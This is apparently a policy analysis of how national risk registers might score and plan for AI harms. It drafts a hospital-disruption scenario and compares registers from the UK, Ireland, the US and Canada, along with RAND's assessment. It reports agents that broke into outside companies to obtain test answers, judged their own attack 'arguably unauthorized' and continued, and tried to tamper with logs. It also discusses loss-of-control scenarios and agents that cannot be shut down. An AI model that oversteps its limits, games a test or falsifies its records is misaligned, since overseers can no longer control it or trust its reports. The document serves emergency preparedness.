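The eight days and the 1,200 agents come from the Hugging Face breach, and the 30% comes from WannaCry. The three weeks on paper is a guess that health officials would need to replace. The scenario has the agents disrupt hospitals by overloading systems because this has already happened on a small scale. On 4 July OpenAI's agents brought down an internal server by using it too heavily, with no sign that they were trying to. The other cause of disruption, disconnection by the defenders, comes from the health entry.

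The draft describes a smaller-scale event than the official ransomware scenario does, so critics could object that it is not the worst plausible case. Choosing a worse one is difficult because, with only one major precedent, nobody can be confident about which extremes are unlikely enough to leave out. Officials could defend 30% because a real event has reached it, or 100% by arguing that agents share access quickly and that many hospitals may depend on the same supplier. Experts could then dispute whichever figure officials chose.

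A scenario about a different essential service would need different consequences. In the Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, the worst case is a sudden loss of piped water, or water that is unsafe even after boiling, with effects on schools, hospitals and prisons. According to the 2026 guide, the standard response may be overwhelmed if an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks, and officials may then consider evacuating people. A writer could keep the draft's trigger and assumptions and take the rest from the water entry.

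Recovery in an AI scenario includes deciding whether the source of the harm may start running again, a decision that a ransomware attack does not involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should find out which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

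METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower initial inquiry to give the public basic facts sooner. A developer would lose time and money while it waited, but the July timeline is a strong argument for waiting. OpenAI resumed testing after it rebuilt the damaged server, and its agents were back on the internet by 8 July, three days after security staff opened the incident.

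### Where the form resists

The hardest question in filling in this entry is whether the harm is malicious. The UK government uses the answer to decide how to estimate likelihood and whether to look two or five years ahead. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. If malicious harm is harm that a person intends, the breach was non-malicious and belongs in the same category as a flood or a burst pipe.

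Unlike a flood, the agents searched for weaknesses, chose targets and changed tactics when something failed. OpenAI published part of the reasoning of one agent, which described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on to get a solution. Planners therefore have to allow for an agent looking for gaps in their defences, which they do not have to do for a river.

The method for malicious risks therefore fits only part of the problem. Assessors could judge the agents' capability and the vulnerability of likely targets, as they do for criminals. They would have trouble judging intent, since an official predicting who might attack Hugging Face would have considered thieves, rivals and foreign states, but probably not a group of agents looking for the answers to a test. Assessors would instead need to know how readily agents exceed their instructions when a task is hard,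 and the companies that run the agents hold the best evidence on that.

A five-year assessment period is also awkward for accidental intrusions, because the capabilities of AI agents change quickly and officials would have to guess what agents will be able to do in 2031. Officials could reasonably make an exception by classifying the harm as non-malicious but still assessing it over two years, provided that they explain the exception in the entry.

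China's plan lists cyber incidents under accidents, while crimes and terrorist attacks come under social security. An official therefore does not have to decide what an agent intended before choosing who responds to a cyber incident.

The distinction matters less to responders. Hugging Face worked out that autonomous agents had carried out the intrusion and removed them without knowing which model they used. It suspected that someone had either evaded a commercial model's restrictions or used a freely available model that had none. A hospital that loses its booking system will not know on the first morning whether criminals or a software company's test caused the problem, so its plan has to work in both cases.

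The start of the event is also unclear. The Hugging Face breach could be dated to 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet, to 11 July, when agents broke into an outside company, or to 16 July, when the public learned of it. Officials who want to count occurrences over two or five years need to pick one kind of date. The draft dates the event from the loss of a service, because planners have nothing to coordinate until then. This choice would make the earlier intrusion mere background in the register, even though that may be the only stage at which stopping the agents would prevent the emergency.

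Response capabilities are also a problem, because some of them belong to a private company, possibly abroad. In a national power cut, according to the UK government's update on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, the energy department would work with the National Energy System Operator to restore supplies, while other departments dealt with the effects on their own sectors and the Cabinet Office coordinated. In the model entry, the company running the agents takes the operator's place, but for the first eight days it does not know that it has a role. An AI entry therefore has to include a search for that company.

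### Exercising against the scenario

A written scenario is useful mainly because people can rehearse it. China's government recently set out how to do this in a national standard on building scenarios for emergency plans, *应急预案情景构建方法* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since 1 July 2026. Planners first choose and develop a scenario, then work out the tasks it would create, compare those tasks with their capabilities, and revise the plan.

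Applying the method to the model entry would soon reveal gaps. On the first day of an exercise, hospital managers would learn that the booking system had failed and find out how many staff could still work with paper records. On the second day, the supplier would report thousands of automated actions from many addresses, and the organisers could announce that the commercial AI tools had refused to analyse the logs. Anyone without an alternative would lose time. On the third day, somebody would have to decide which AI developers to call, what evidence to send them, and what to do if a developer replied that it had found nothing.

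Officials could face a harder decision if a developer suspects its agents but cannot tell which ones are responsible. The developer could stop all of them, including those that other hospitals and businesses rely on. Officials would have to weigh the certain disruption of a shutdown against the uncertain disruption of leaving the agents running, and a foreign company might make the final choice. If nobody has the authority to request a shutdown, it is better to discover this in an exercise than in an emergency.

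An entry doesn't guarantee that anyone will hold the exercise, as the National Audit Office found with severe space weather.

### One scenario or several

The UK's pandemic planning is a warning against relying on a single written scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too much on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with illness and deaths, with too little attention to preventing its spread. The Inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

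An AI entry could easily repeat the mistake. Officials writing one soon after the breach would naturally describe a test at a large American company, with agents seeking answers and a developer that can switch them off. The last assumption is the worrying one. Influenza planners thought they could do little to stop a new virus spreading, so they barely prepared to try. If AI planners assume that a developer can always stop its agents, they may not prepare for a case in which it can't.

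In response to the Inquiry, the UK government brought in external experts to challenge the classified assessments and started a national programme of exercises, according to the foreword to its 2025 register. It had already replaced the influenza scenario with a general one in 2023. Professional Security wrote that this should leave the country better prepared for most forms of pandemic. Planning for consequences that different causes share also limits the damage if planners guess the cause wrongly.

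This is a reasonable answer for pandemics, because hospital beds, staff and protective equipment are useful against many diseases. It only partly answers the Inquiry, because a general scenario still has one set of numbers for how many people fall ill and die. A general scenario would also work less well for AI. An entry for "an AI failure that disrupts services" would be unlikely to be wrong, but it would probably omit the search for the developer and the decision about switching off other agents. Without those, the plan would be much like the one for any digital outage.

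Writing several scenarios would keep the detail without relying on one version. The UK already has three kinds of flood on its grid. UKHSA covers many infections separately in its health assessment, even though it considers respiratory infections with pandemic potential the greatest risk. To keep the number of scenarios manageable, governments can apply the UK's test for a new scenario to the variations in the model entry, asking whether each would need a substantially different plan.

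| Variation | What changes for planners | Separate scenario? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal directs the agents | Police look for a person, and there may be a ransom demand | No, the cyber attack entries cover it |
| The agents work for a business customer | The developer may have to suspend a service that other customers need | Possibly |
| The agents run on a model that anyone can download | No developer can switch them off, so responders must find each machine | Yes |
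| The agents falsify logs | Responders cannot trust the record of what happened, and recovery takes longer | Possibly, or an extra problem in every exercise |
| The agents enter a water company | Only the consequences change | No, the water entries supply them |

The case for a separate scenario is strongest for a downloadable model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable capabilities soon. If agents running on a downloaded model broke into a hospital supplier, the model's developer could not stop them. Responders would have to ask hosting companies to shut down individual machines, possibly in many countries, while the agents looked for others. Falsified logs are easier to imagine, since the agents in July already tried to tamper with some, but they do not need a separate scenario because planners can add them to any version of the exercise.

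Several scenarios would take more of the owner's time, leaving less for risks such as floods. They need not crowd the public grid, because officials could plot them as one averaged dot, as they do for cyber attacks on infrastructure, although the average would hide a severe scenario behind milder ones. If a department had time for only two, the test at a known developer and the downloadable model would be a good choice, because planners would have to prepare for cases both with and without somebody to call.

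## Giving AI its own entry or its own assessment

An AI scenario covers one event and leaves out the rest of the subject. Some governments have instead named AI itself as a risk, in a list of strategic concerns, a law, or a document about AI alone. Officials can then include AI without first deciding whether it is an event, a trend or a cause, but two governments' entries for "artificial intelligence" can cover quite different things.

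### A name on a list

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's office, produces a list of strategic risks, and the Department of Defence produces a list of emergencies.

The latest strategic list, the Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024), contains 24 risks in five groups. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is one of the five technological risks, alongside energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other groups include housing, migration and the future direction of the European Union. The government wants the list to be a basis for political and public discussion. Its entries, including AI, are subjects rather than events, so nobody has to say when they would happen.

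Ireland introduced the list after the 2008 financial crisis and designed the process to guard against "group think", according to the OECD's *Country case study* on how the country manages emerging risks. A steering group with members from every department drafts the list, reviews the literature and consults the public. The group does not rank the risks, assign them to owners or recommend responses. Departments have to set their own priorities.

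An entry with so few requirements can cover very different kinds of risk. According to Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023), officials wrote in the previous edition of Ireland's assessment that AI might spread conspiracy theories, reshape jobs and create political instability. The first would worsen an existing problem, the second is a slow trend and the third could end in an emergency. Readers can't tell which of the three worries the government most.

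The Defence list works much more like the UK's register. Expert groups place each risk on a matrix of likelihood and impact and state their confidence in the assessment, and a lead department is responsible for each risk. The latest edition, published in March 2024, has four key risks: a pandemic, a cyber attack, an infection resistant to antimicrobial drugs, and the disruption of critical supply chains. The UK classifies antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk. Ireland's emergency framework also names 50 types of emergency and divides them among eight departments, which must have plans for them.

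Defence officials use the strategic list to find risks that might become national emergencies. If a risk isn't ready for scoring, they flag it as "emerging", and its lead department reports on it at each meeting of a government task force. The department can drop the risk, keep watching it or move it to full assessment. AI could move from a topic to a scored entry this way, once somebody had described an event to assess.

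The OECD found weaknesses in this arrangement that matter for AI. Each expert group looks for emerging risks within its own field, so all of them may miss a risk that crosses several fields. The Defence Department also defines emerging risks as likely to appear in the medium to long term, although some might appear within days. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so over a weekend. The OECD also found no evidence that Ireland had held exercises for emerging risks, and one official asked, "How do you exercise an emerging risk?" With AI, one answer is to describe a single event and rehearse the response to it.

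Irish officials also treat AI as a driver. Mondaq's *Cyber Threats Facing Ireland's Critical Services, Systems And Infrastructure* describes a national cyber risk assessment from December 2025 that lists evolving technology, including AI, as one of three systemic risks. According to the assessment, building language models into critical infrastructure creates new targets for attackers, who can, for example, hide instructions in material that a model reads (prompt injection).

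The government published no edition of the strategic list in 2025, the first gap since 2014 apart from the disruption of COVID-19, according to The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (2026). In March 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, told the Green Party leader that the 2024 assessment "remains valid today" and that the next would come later in the year. The government had given a similar assurance in 2025. It had still not published a new edition by 12 October 2026, according to the newspaper's *No national risk assessment published for more than two years* (2026).

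Martin's claim holds for AI only in the sense that AI is still a risk. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British report, cites an estimate that the length of the longest software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The measure covers only one kind of work, but anything officials wrote in 2024 about what AI could do is now out of date.

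Martin also said that the list was never meant to replace departments' detailed planning. This is a fair defence for pandemics and floods, which have plans with or without the list, but it is weaker for AI unless some department has a detailed AI plan.

### Why RAND gave AI no probability

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the United States Congress listed AI as one of six catastrophic threats, along with nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and impacts by asteroids and comets. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Its threshold for a catastrophe is much higher than a national register's. An event that killed 1,001 people would be catastrophic in the UK's scoring but far too small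 for the act.

The government commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation, which published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024). The researchers describe AI as something closer to a risk driver, although Congress had listed it alongside asteroids as if both were the same kind of hazard. They write that AI has no physical effect of its own, and compare it to petrol poured on a fire. Most of their analysis of AI's dangers concerns how it might affect other risks.

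They think an AI system is unlikely to launch nuclear weapons by itself, and that it is much more likely to give a false warning of an attack that prompts a leader to retaliate. A government might also trust its AI too much, believe that it could find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles, and strike first. For pandemics, AI could help more people design dangerous pathogens, but they would still need the equipment and skill to make them.

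The researchers consider a takeover by AI separately. They found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years, and judged its likelihood over a century unknowable. One of them, Benjamin Boudreaux, said at an event that RAND described in a newsletter that he was worried less about a sudden event than about harms that worsen over time. He said AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe", like climate change. The researchers who assessed AI as a single threat therefore described it as a risk driver, a possible disaster and a chronic risk.

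They had two reasons for not giving the AI threat a probability:

- **Evidence.** AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. Asking experts for estimates is a common substitute, but the researchers thought it would probably fall short for a risk so new and so poorly understood.
- **Comparison.** Multiplying probability by harm allows planners to rank risks, but these six come from very different processes, and the evidence for them differs just as much. The researchers thought that ranking them this way would hide more than it revealed.

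Geologists can estimate the yearly chance of a supereruption at 0.0067%, or about 0.2% over the 30 years the act covers. An asteroid about 300 metres wide, large enough to devastate a country, hits Earth roughly once in 100,000 years, which gives a 0.03% chance over the same period. For AI, by contrast, the researchers wrote only that the likelihood was "deeply uncertain", a term they use when analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes.

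Some of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from the other risks AI worsens. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to over 80%, so nobody can say what that chance becomes when AI raises it.

In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. The figure in a similar 2019 survey was 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Willis and colleagues treat such figures as a record of what people in the field think, and as a reason for more research.

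That seems right for a question as broad as "an AI catastrophe", but it doesn't mean that every AI harm is impossible to estimate. British officials score terrorist attacks, although their task is easier because each scenario describes one event within two years. Part of RAND's difficulty was that it had to consider every way AI might contribute to a global disaster over 30 years.

For each of the six threats, the researchers asked how it arises, what harm it does, what people can do about it and how good the evidence is, instead of assigning probabilities. They then charted the quality of the evidence against the geographical reach of the harm. AI appears on the chart twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose goals conflict with ours. Congress gave Willis and colleagues a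 single heading for AI, but they found it useful to divide the subject.

Their treatment of emergency response is the weakest part. For every other threat they list ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food for nuclear war or evacuating people from the path of an asteroid. For AI they call this "not applicable", because it might lead to catastrophe in too many undefined ways. But by their own account AI mainly worsens nuclear war and pandemics, and they list responses to both. A government could use its pandemic plan whether or not AI had helped to design the pathogen. That label is reasonable only for a disaster unlike any of the others, and even there the model entry for a rogue agent shows that officials can plan for a smaller version.

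The assessment also predates the Hugging Face breach. In 2024 the researchers could describe takeover scenarios as thought exercises with little empirical support. The breach was far from a takeover, but it provided a detailed record of agents acting outside human control. By March 2026 other RAND researchers were asking what to do about such risks. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts on which measures would best reduce the probability of catastrophe, and the harms they considered included loss of human control.

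### Registers that outsiders cannot read

In March 2025 President Trump also ordered a national risk register for the United States, in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The register is meant to assess and quantify risks to critical infrastructure, according to the National Association of Counties' summary, *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*. BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* gives a deadline of 240 days, which fell on 13 November 2025. The White House does not appear to have published a register since then, and it is unclear whether one exists inside the government.

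It is also unclear how such a register would treat AI. The order opens with cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples of risks. A register of risks to infrastructure could include an AI agent shutting down a power grid, but probably not job losses or the slow decline of human influence. Officials would also have to quantify every risk they included, which RAND had declined to do for AI the year before. The easiest solution for them would be to record AI as something that makes cyber attacks more likely.

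NACo also reports that the new strategy accompanying the register will replace the traditional "all-hazards" approach, in which governments prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share, with one based on assessed risks. This could weaken preparation for AI risks if governments base spending on the numbers in a register, because a risk without a number may get no money.

In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has an unpublished AI Risk Register. Jarvis told MPs that it includes loss-of-control scenarios and covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", across national security, defence, the economy and society. Every entry is about AI, so AI has no entry of its own. The register could also include biased decisions and job losses, which would let the department compare harms that other British documents treat separately.

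The government has not said how many risks the register contains, whether officials score them, how often they update it or who sees it. Eight days after Jarvis's answer, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department that keeps the register, replied to a question about what assessment the government had made of advanced AI. He mentioned the AI Security Institute and the National Security Strategy but not the register. The omission may only mean that different officials drafted the two answers, but it suggests that MPs have to word their questions precisely to find out what the government has assessed.

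Canada has a roughly comparable document, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023). It is marked "for official use only" but became public as an exhibit in the country's inquiry into foreign interference. In May 2023 officials wrote that AI would probably become part of the infrastructure beneath many economic and social functions, and that unexpected leaps in capability could lead to "moments of strategic surprise".

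Because the Canadian document is public, anyone can compare it with what happened later. The first forecast looks sound, and the second fairly describes July 2026, when OpenAI took more than a week to learn what its agents had done. People outside government can't check any forecasts in the British register this way, so they can neither credit the department for good ones nor point out bad ones.

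### Scenarios for a whole future

The most detailed recent British document that deals only with AI is *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026. The Government Office for Science produced it with the AI Security Institute and the science department. Each of its five scenarios describes the state of the world in 2030, including who controls the best models, how many people have lost work and how well countries cooperate. Scenarios in the National Risk Register each describe a single event instead.

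| Scenario | Progress in AI by 2030 | What the world looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Slows | Few people adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Many people use AI, and security measures struggle to contain the harms |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
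| Take-Off | Speeds up sharply | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and misaligned systems pose severe risks |

For the first set of scenarios, in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts identified five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and whether it stays under control. They defined two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations (2⁵). They removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, the office made job losses a separate, sixth factor and rewrote the evidence.

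The office rates each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six factors. Unlike the scores in a risk register, these ratings do not measure likelihood or harm. A 5 for capability, for example, describes how advanced AI is in that future. The office excluded likelihoods from the report, and it argues that deep uncertainty, unlike ordinary risk, does not go away when people collect more data or calculate probabilities.

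Officials intended the scenarios as a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. This could help keep risk owners from making different assumptions about AI. For example, if the owners of the water and police entries both started from the Augmented Growth scenario, their scores would at least be consistent.

They would still have to choose a scenario, and the document gives them no basis for doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner thinks a severe cyber attack has a 10% chance in Slow Burn and a 40% chance in Take-Off. If the probability of Take-Off is 10% and that of Slow Burn is 90%, the overall chance of an attack is 13%, which scores 4. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the overall chance is 28%, which scores 5. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the scenarios, which the office left out. This calculation is also simplified, because the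 office says that the real future will mix elements of all five scenarios and may move from one to another.

There are two smaller mismatches. The scenarios describe 2030, while a score given in late 2026 for a malicious attack covers the period to late 2028. The office also assumed that the British government would not intervene, so that departments could test policies against the scenarios. But an owner estimating a real likelihood has to allow for what the government is doing.

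The report discusses loss of control, which the AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis omits. Officials write that AI could cause serious harm, possibly even existential harm, if governments do not intervene. They list AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could do significant damage even without dramatic progress. The UK government published this warning in a document that carries the notice "This is not a statement of policy".

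### Published, scored, comparable, tied to plans

The table compares the five documents that name AI as a risk or are entirely about it. It includes Ireland's emergency list as an example of an ordinary register.

| Document | Published? | Scored? | Comparable with other risks? | Tied to response plans? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland's strategic list | Yes, last in September 2024 | No | Barely: AI is one of 24 unranked topics | No |
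| Assessment by Willis and colleagues | Yes, in 2024 | Not for AI | Partly: the same questions for six threats | No: response "not applicable" to AI |
| US National Risk Register | Apparently not | Meant to be | Probably, if AI is in it | Unknown |
| UK AI Risk Register | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scenarios by the Government Office for Science | Yes, in June 2026 | Yes, but not for likelihood or harm | No | No, though departments can test plans against them |
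| *Ireland's emergency list* | Yes, in March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through lead departments |

None of the three published documents about AI includes a likelihood or impact score, or a link to a response plan. The British register might include both, which makes its secrecy frustrating. It may be the only one of the five that a planner could use directly.

RAND's assessment comes closest to a real comparison of AI with other risks. It shows that the evidence on AI is much weaker than the evidence on asteroids, and that human decisions affect the risk from AI, as they do the risk from nuclear war. This helps in deciding where to spend research money, but not in deciding how much a government should spend on protecting hospitals from AI failures compared with pandemics.

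### The whole picture, and its price

The best argument for a separate assessment is that it lets one department see all of AI's effects at once, which the owner of a single risk cannot do. A department with a register for AI alone can notice that the same model is a problem for banks, hospitals and the police. It can include harms that have no place in an emergency register, such as the gradual loss of human influence. It can also weigh AI's benefits against its dangers. Willis and colleagues contrast AI in this respect with supervolcanoes, which have no benefits.

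A separate document also has more room to cover AI than the four-page chapter in the Chronic Risks Analysis. RAND's researchers could explain how AI might lead to a pandemic, what would stand in the way, and how confident they were.

A risk can have its own document without having an owner, though. Ireland's officials deliberately assign no owners to their strategic risks, and the Government Office for Science advises departments without running any response. Only the British register clearly belongs to a department responsible for AI. That department owns the list of risks, but other bodies have the power to prepare hospitals or police forces for them.

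Companies face the same choice. Help Net Security's *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* reports on a 2025 survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders by the consultancy Gartner. In the survey, 54% said they record AI both as its own entry and within other entries, while the share using only a separate entry fell from 36% to 23% in a year.

Funding is another reason for governments not to rely on a separate document. A national register lets officials compare different kinds of risk. If they give a new digital outage scenario the same scores as an existing emergency, the department responsible for the new scenario can ask why it gets less funding. In a register that covers only AI, loss of control is compared only with other AI risks, such as biased software and deepfakes. The department might rank it first, but the Treasury still wouldn't know whether it deserved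 more money than flood defences.

Defenders of separate assessments could answer that AI would lose a competition with risks such as floods, whose costs planners know. A risk with poor evidence and no past disaster may do better when people consider it on its own. This argument has some merit, because RAND recommended developing plans for catastrophic risks "supported with adequate evidence", a standard AI did not meet in the same assessment. But a separate assessment is also easy to neglect. Ireland missed a year of its strategic list, and Martin could say that the old one was good enough, partly because no emergency plan depended on it. The Defence list is harder to drop, because an EU decision requires the assessment and departments use it to prepare.

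Secrecy adds to the problem, though a government has good reasons to withhold some details of an AI register, such as which systems an agent could enter most easily or what a model can explain about making a weapon. In the National Risk Register, officials group the most sensitive risks. The science department could follow that example and publish the headings of its own register, the main assumptions behind its loss-of-control scenarios, and its confidence in them.

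The assumptions are the most important part of the scenario to publish. If the department's scenario assumes a developer can switch off its agents, an outside expert could object that downloadable models have no such switch. Publishing doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a mistake. The influenza scenario that misled Britain's pandemic planners was public for years and still went largely unchallenged. But if a scenario is unpublished, only the people who wrote it and their colleagues can find its mistakes.

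## Scoring an AI entry for likelihood and impact

The draft entry for AI agents that disrupt hospitals has no likelihood or impact score yet. To score it, officials have to decide several times what kind of event it is, and each decision can change the score even when the evidence stays the same.

### Qualifying for a score

Officials first check whether a risk belongs in the assessment. Under an earlier version of the NSRA method, described in an internal guide released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. (The guide gives this in one place as 0.00001%, which is 100 times too small.) For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. Agents looking for test answers have no such intent, so officials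 would have needed to estimate a probability, although almost any estimate would pass so low a threshold.

Two other rules were harder to satisfy. Officials set a risk aside for later review if they lacked the evidence to assess it, or if its impact resembled that of a more likely risk. The draft entry might have failed both, since it has only one major precedent and its effects on patients resemble those of ransomware. The second rule kept the list short, but officials judged similarity only by impact. They now also consider whether the risks would need different planning, which helps the draft entry.

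### Two years or five

Suppose that AI agents break into three outside companies a year worldwide, that one intrusion in 20 reaches a company running systems for British hospitals, and that one in ten of those forces 30% of NHS trusts to switch to paper records. Multiplying these invented figures (3 × 0.05 × 0.1) gives about a 1.5% chance a year that the scenario occurs.

If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a yearly chance of 1.5%, this is 1 − 0.985², or 3.0%, over two years, which falls in band 3. Over five years it is 1 − 0.985⁵, or 7.3%, which falls in band 4. The UK assesses malicious risks over two years and non-malicious ones over five, so officials who call the event an accident will give it a higher likelihood score than officials who call it an attack.

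The label changes the score whenever the yearly chance is between about 1.0% and 2.5% or between about 5.6% and 13.4%, and in similar ranges at lower rates. Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below, and a five-year period is two and a half times as long as a two-year one, so the label changes the score for more than half of the rates an assessor might plausibly choose.

If the variation in which a criminal directs the agents were exactly as likely each year as the accident, it would score 3 and the accident 4. Other decisions about the entry also affect the score:

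| How officials record the event | Period | Chance | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One scenario, malicious | 2 years | 3.0% | 3 |
| One scenario, non-malicious | 5 years | 7.3% | 4 |
| Three equally likely scenarios, malicious | 2 years | just under 1% each | 2 |
| Three equally likely scenarios, non-malicious | 5 years | 2.5% each | 3 |
| Any break-in by agents worldwide, with or without disruption | 5 years | almost 100% | 5 |
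| Driver of a cyber attack entry that already has a 10% chance | 2 years | 12.7% | 4, as before |
| Chronic risk | none | none | none |

Dividing the entry into three scenarios lowers each score by a band without changing the total risk. Counting every break-in gives the highest likelihood, but most break-ins would do too little damage to qualify for the register.

The Cabinet Office could avoid some of this confusion by publishing the yearly chance beside each score. Readers could then compare an accident with an attack, if the yearly chance stays roughly constant.

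### A chance that changes from year to year

Assuming a constant yearly chance is reasonable for an earthquake but doubtful for AI. The next table starts from the same 1.5% in the first year and shows what happens if the yearly chance then falls, stays the same or rises.

| Yearly chance after the first year | Over two years | Over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every year | 2.2% (band 3) | 2.9% (band 3) |
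| Stays at 1.5% | 3.0% (band 3) | 7.3% (band 4) |
| Doubles every year | 4.5% (band 3) | 40% (band 5) |

In the last row, the yearly chances are 1.5%, 3%, 6%, 12% and 24%. The chance of getting through all five years without the event is 0.985 × 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.76, or 60%, so the five-year risk is 40%. An official who assumed the yearly chance stayed at 1.5% would underestimate that risk by a factor of more than five. About three quarters of the risk falls in the last two years.

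All three cases score 3 over two years, so a two-year score does not show planners that the risk could rise steeply. Over the longer period, the score depends mainly on a guess about the trend.

Officials who assess likelihood over two years can correct the score later. If the chance doubles every year, a new two-year assessment gives 17% (band 4) at the start of the third year and 60% (band 5) at the start of the fifth. This works only if they reassess promptly. HM Government lists three scores that officials changed between the 2023 and 2025 registers, including the likelihood of disruption to global oil trade routes, which rose from 2 to 3. A two-year wait between published scores matters little for the risk of oil disruption, but a risk that doubles every year becomes four times as likely in that time.

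Nobody has good evidence that the yearly chance of such an event is doubling, and it could not keep doubling for long, because it would pass 100% in the eighth year. More capable agents may break into more systems, but developers also learn from incidents, so the chance could fall after a bad one. Officials should at least state the trend they have assumed.

### Which experts officials ask

The 1.5% is a weak estimate because it is the product of three guesses, and it could plausibly be six times too high or too low. The likelihood over two years would be 0.5%, in band 2, if the true figure were a sixth as large, and 17%, in band 4, if it were six times as large.

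When there are too few past events to count, officials can ask experts instead. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this for 24 areas of AI risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers.

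The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round. They estimated severity only in areas where they said they had expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each area. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody added safeguards for AI, and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards.

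A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 areas. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with a confidence interval from about 17% to 26%, and 21.0% for weapons and cyber attacks. With safeguards, the estimate was still above 10% for five areas and at least 5% for all 24.

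If officials copied these figures onto the UK grid, all 24 areas would apparently fall in the same cell as the pandemic. They would stay there even with safeguards, although the experts thought safeguards would cut the figure for dangerous capabilities to 12%.

Copying these estimates into a national register would be a mistake, partly because they cover much broader areas than a register entry does. "Dangerous capabilities" includes misuse, accidents and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and it overlaps with weapons and cyber attacks. The estimates are also for worldwide harm, whereas the UK mainly scores harm at home. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 would be in the UK, enough for an impact score of 5. If countries shared a $100 billion loss in proportion to the size of their economies, the UK would lose about $3 billion, which scores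 4.

The definition of catastrophe combines very different harms. A million deaths is about 1,000 times the UK's fatality threshold for a score of 5, while $100 billion is only a few times the financial threshold for the same score. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial figure from $10 billion because some AI harms may already cost more than that each year. They accept that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when answering.

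The choice of experts probably raised the estimates too. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. The 10% figures are averages, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the average is 9.8%, in band 4, while the median is 2%, in band 3. The researchers describe the results as a summary of expert beliefs, not as real-world frequencies.

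Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. An estimate of 0.1% falls in the lowest band, where officials put a civil nuclear accident in the 2025 register. "AI catastrophe" can therefore fall in band 4 or band 1, depending on which of the two kinds of estimate is used. Some of the gap comes from the definition, since one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. Some probably comes from who answered, because in earlier research specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters did. It isn't possible to tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

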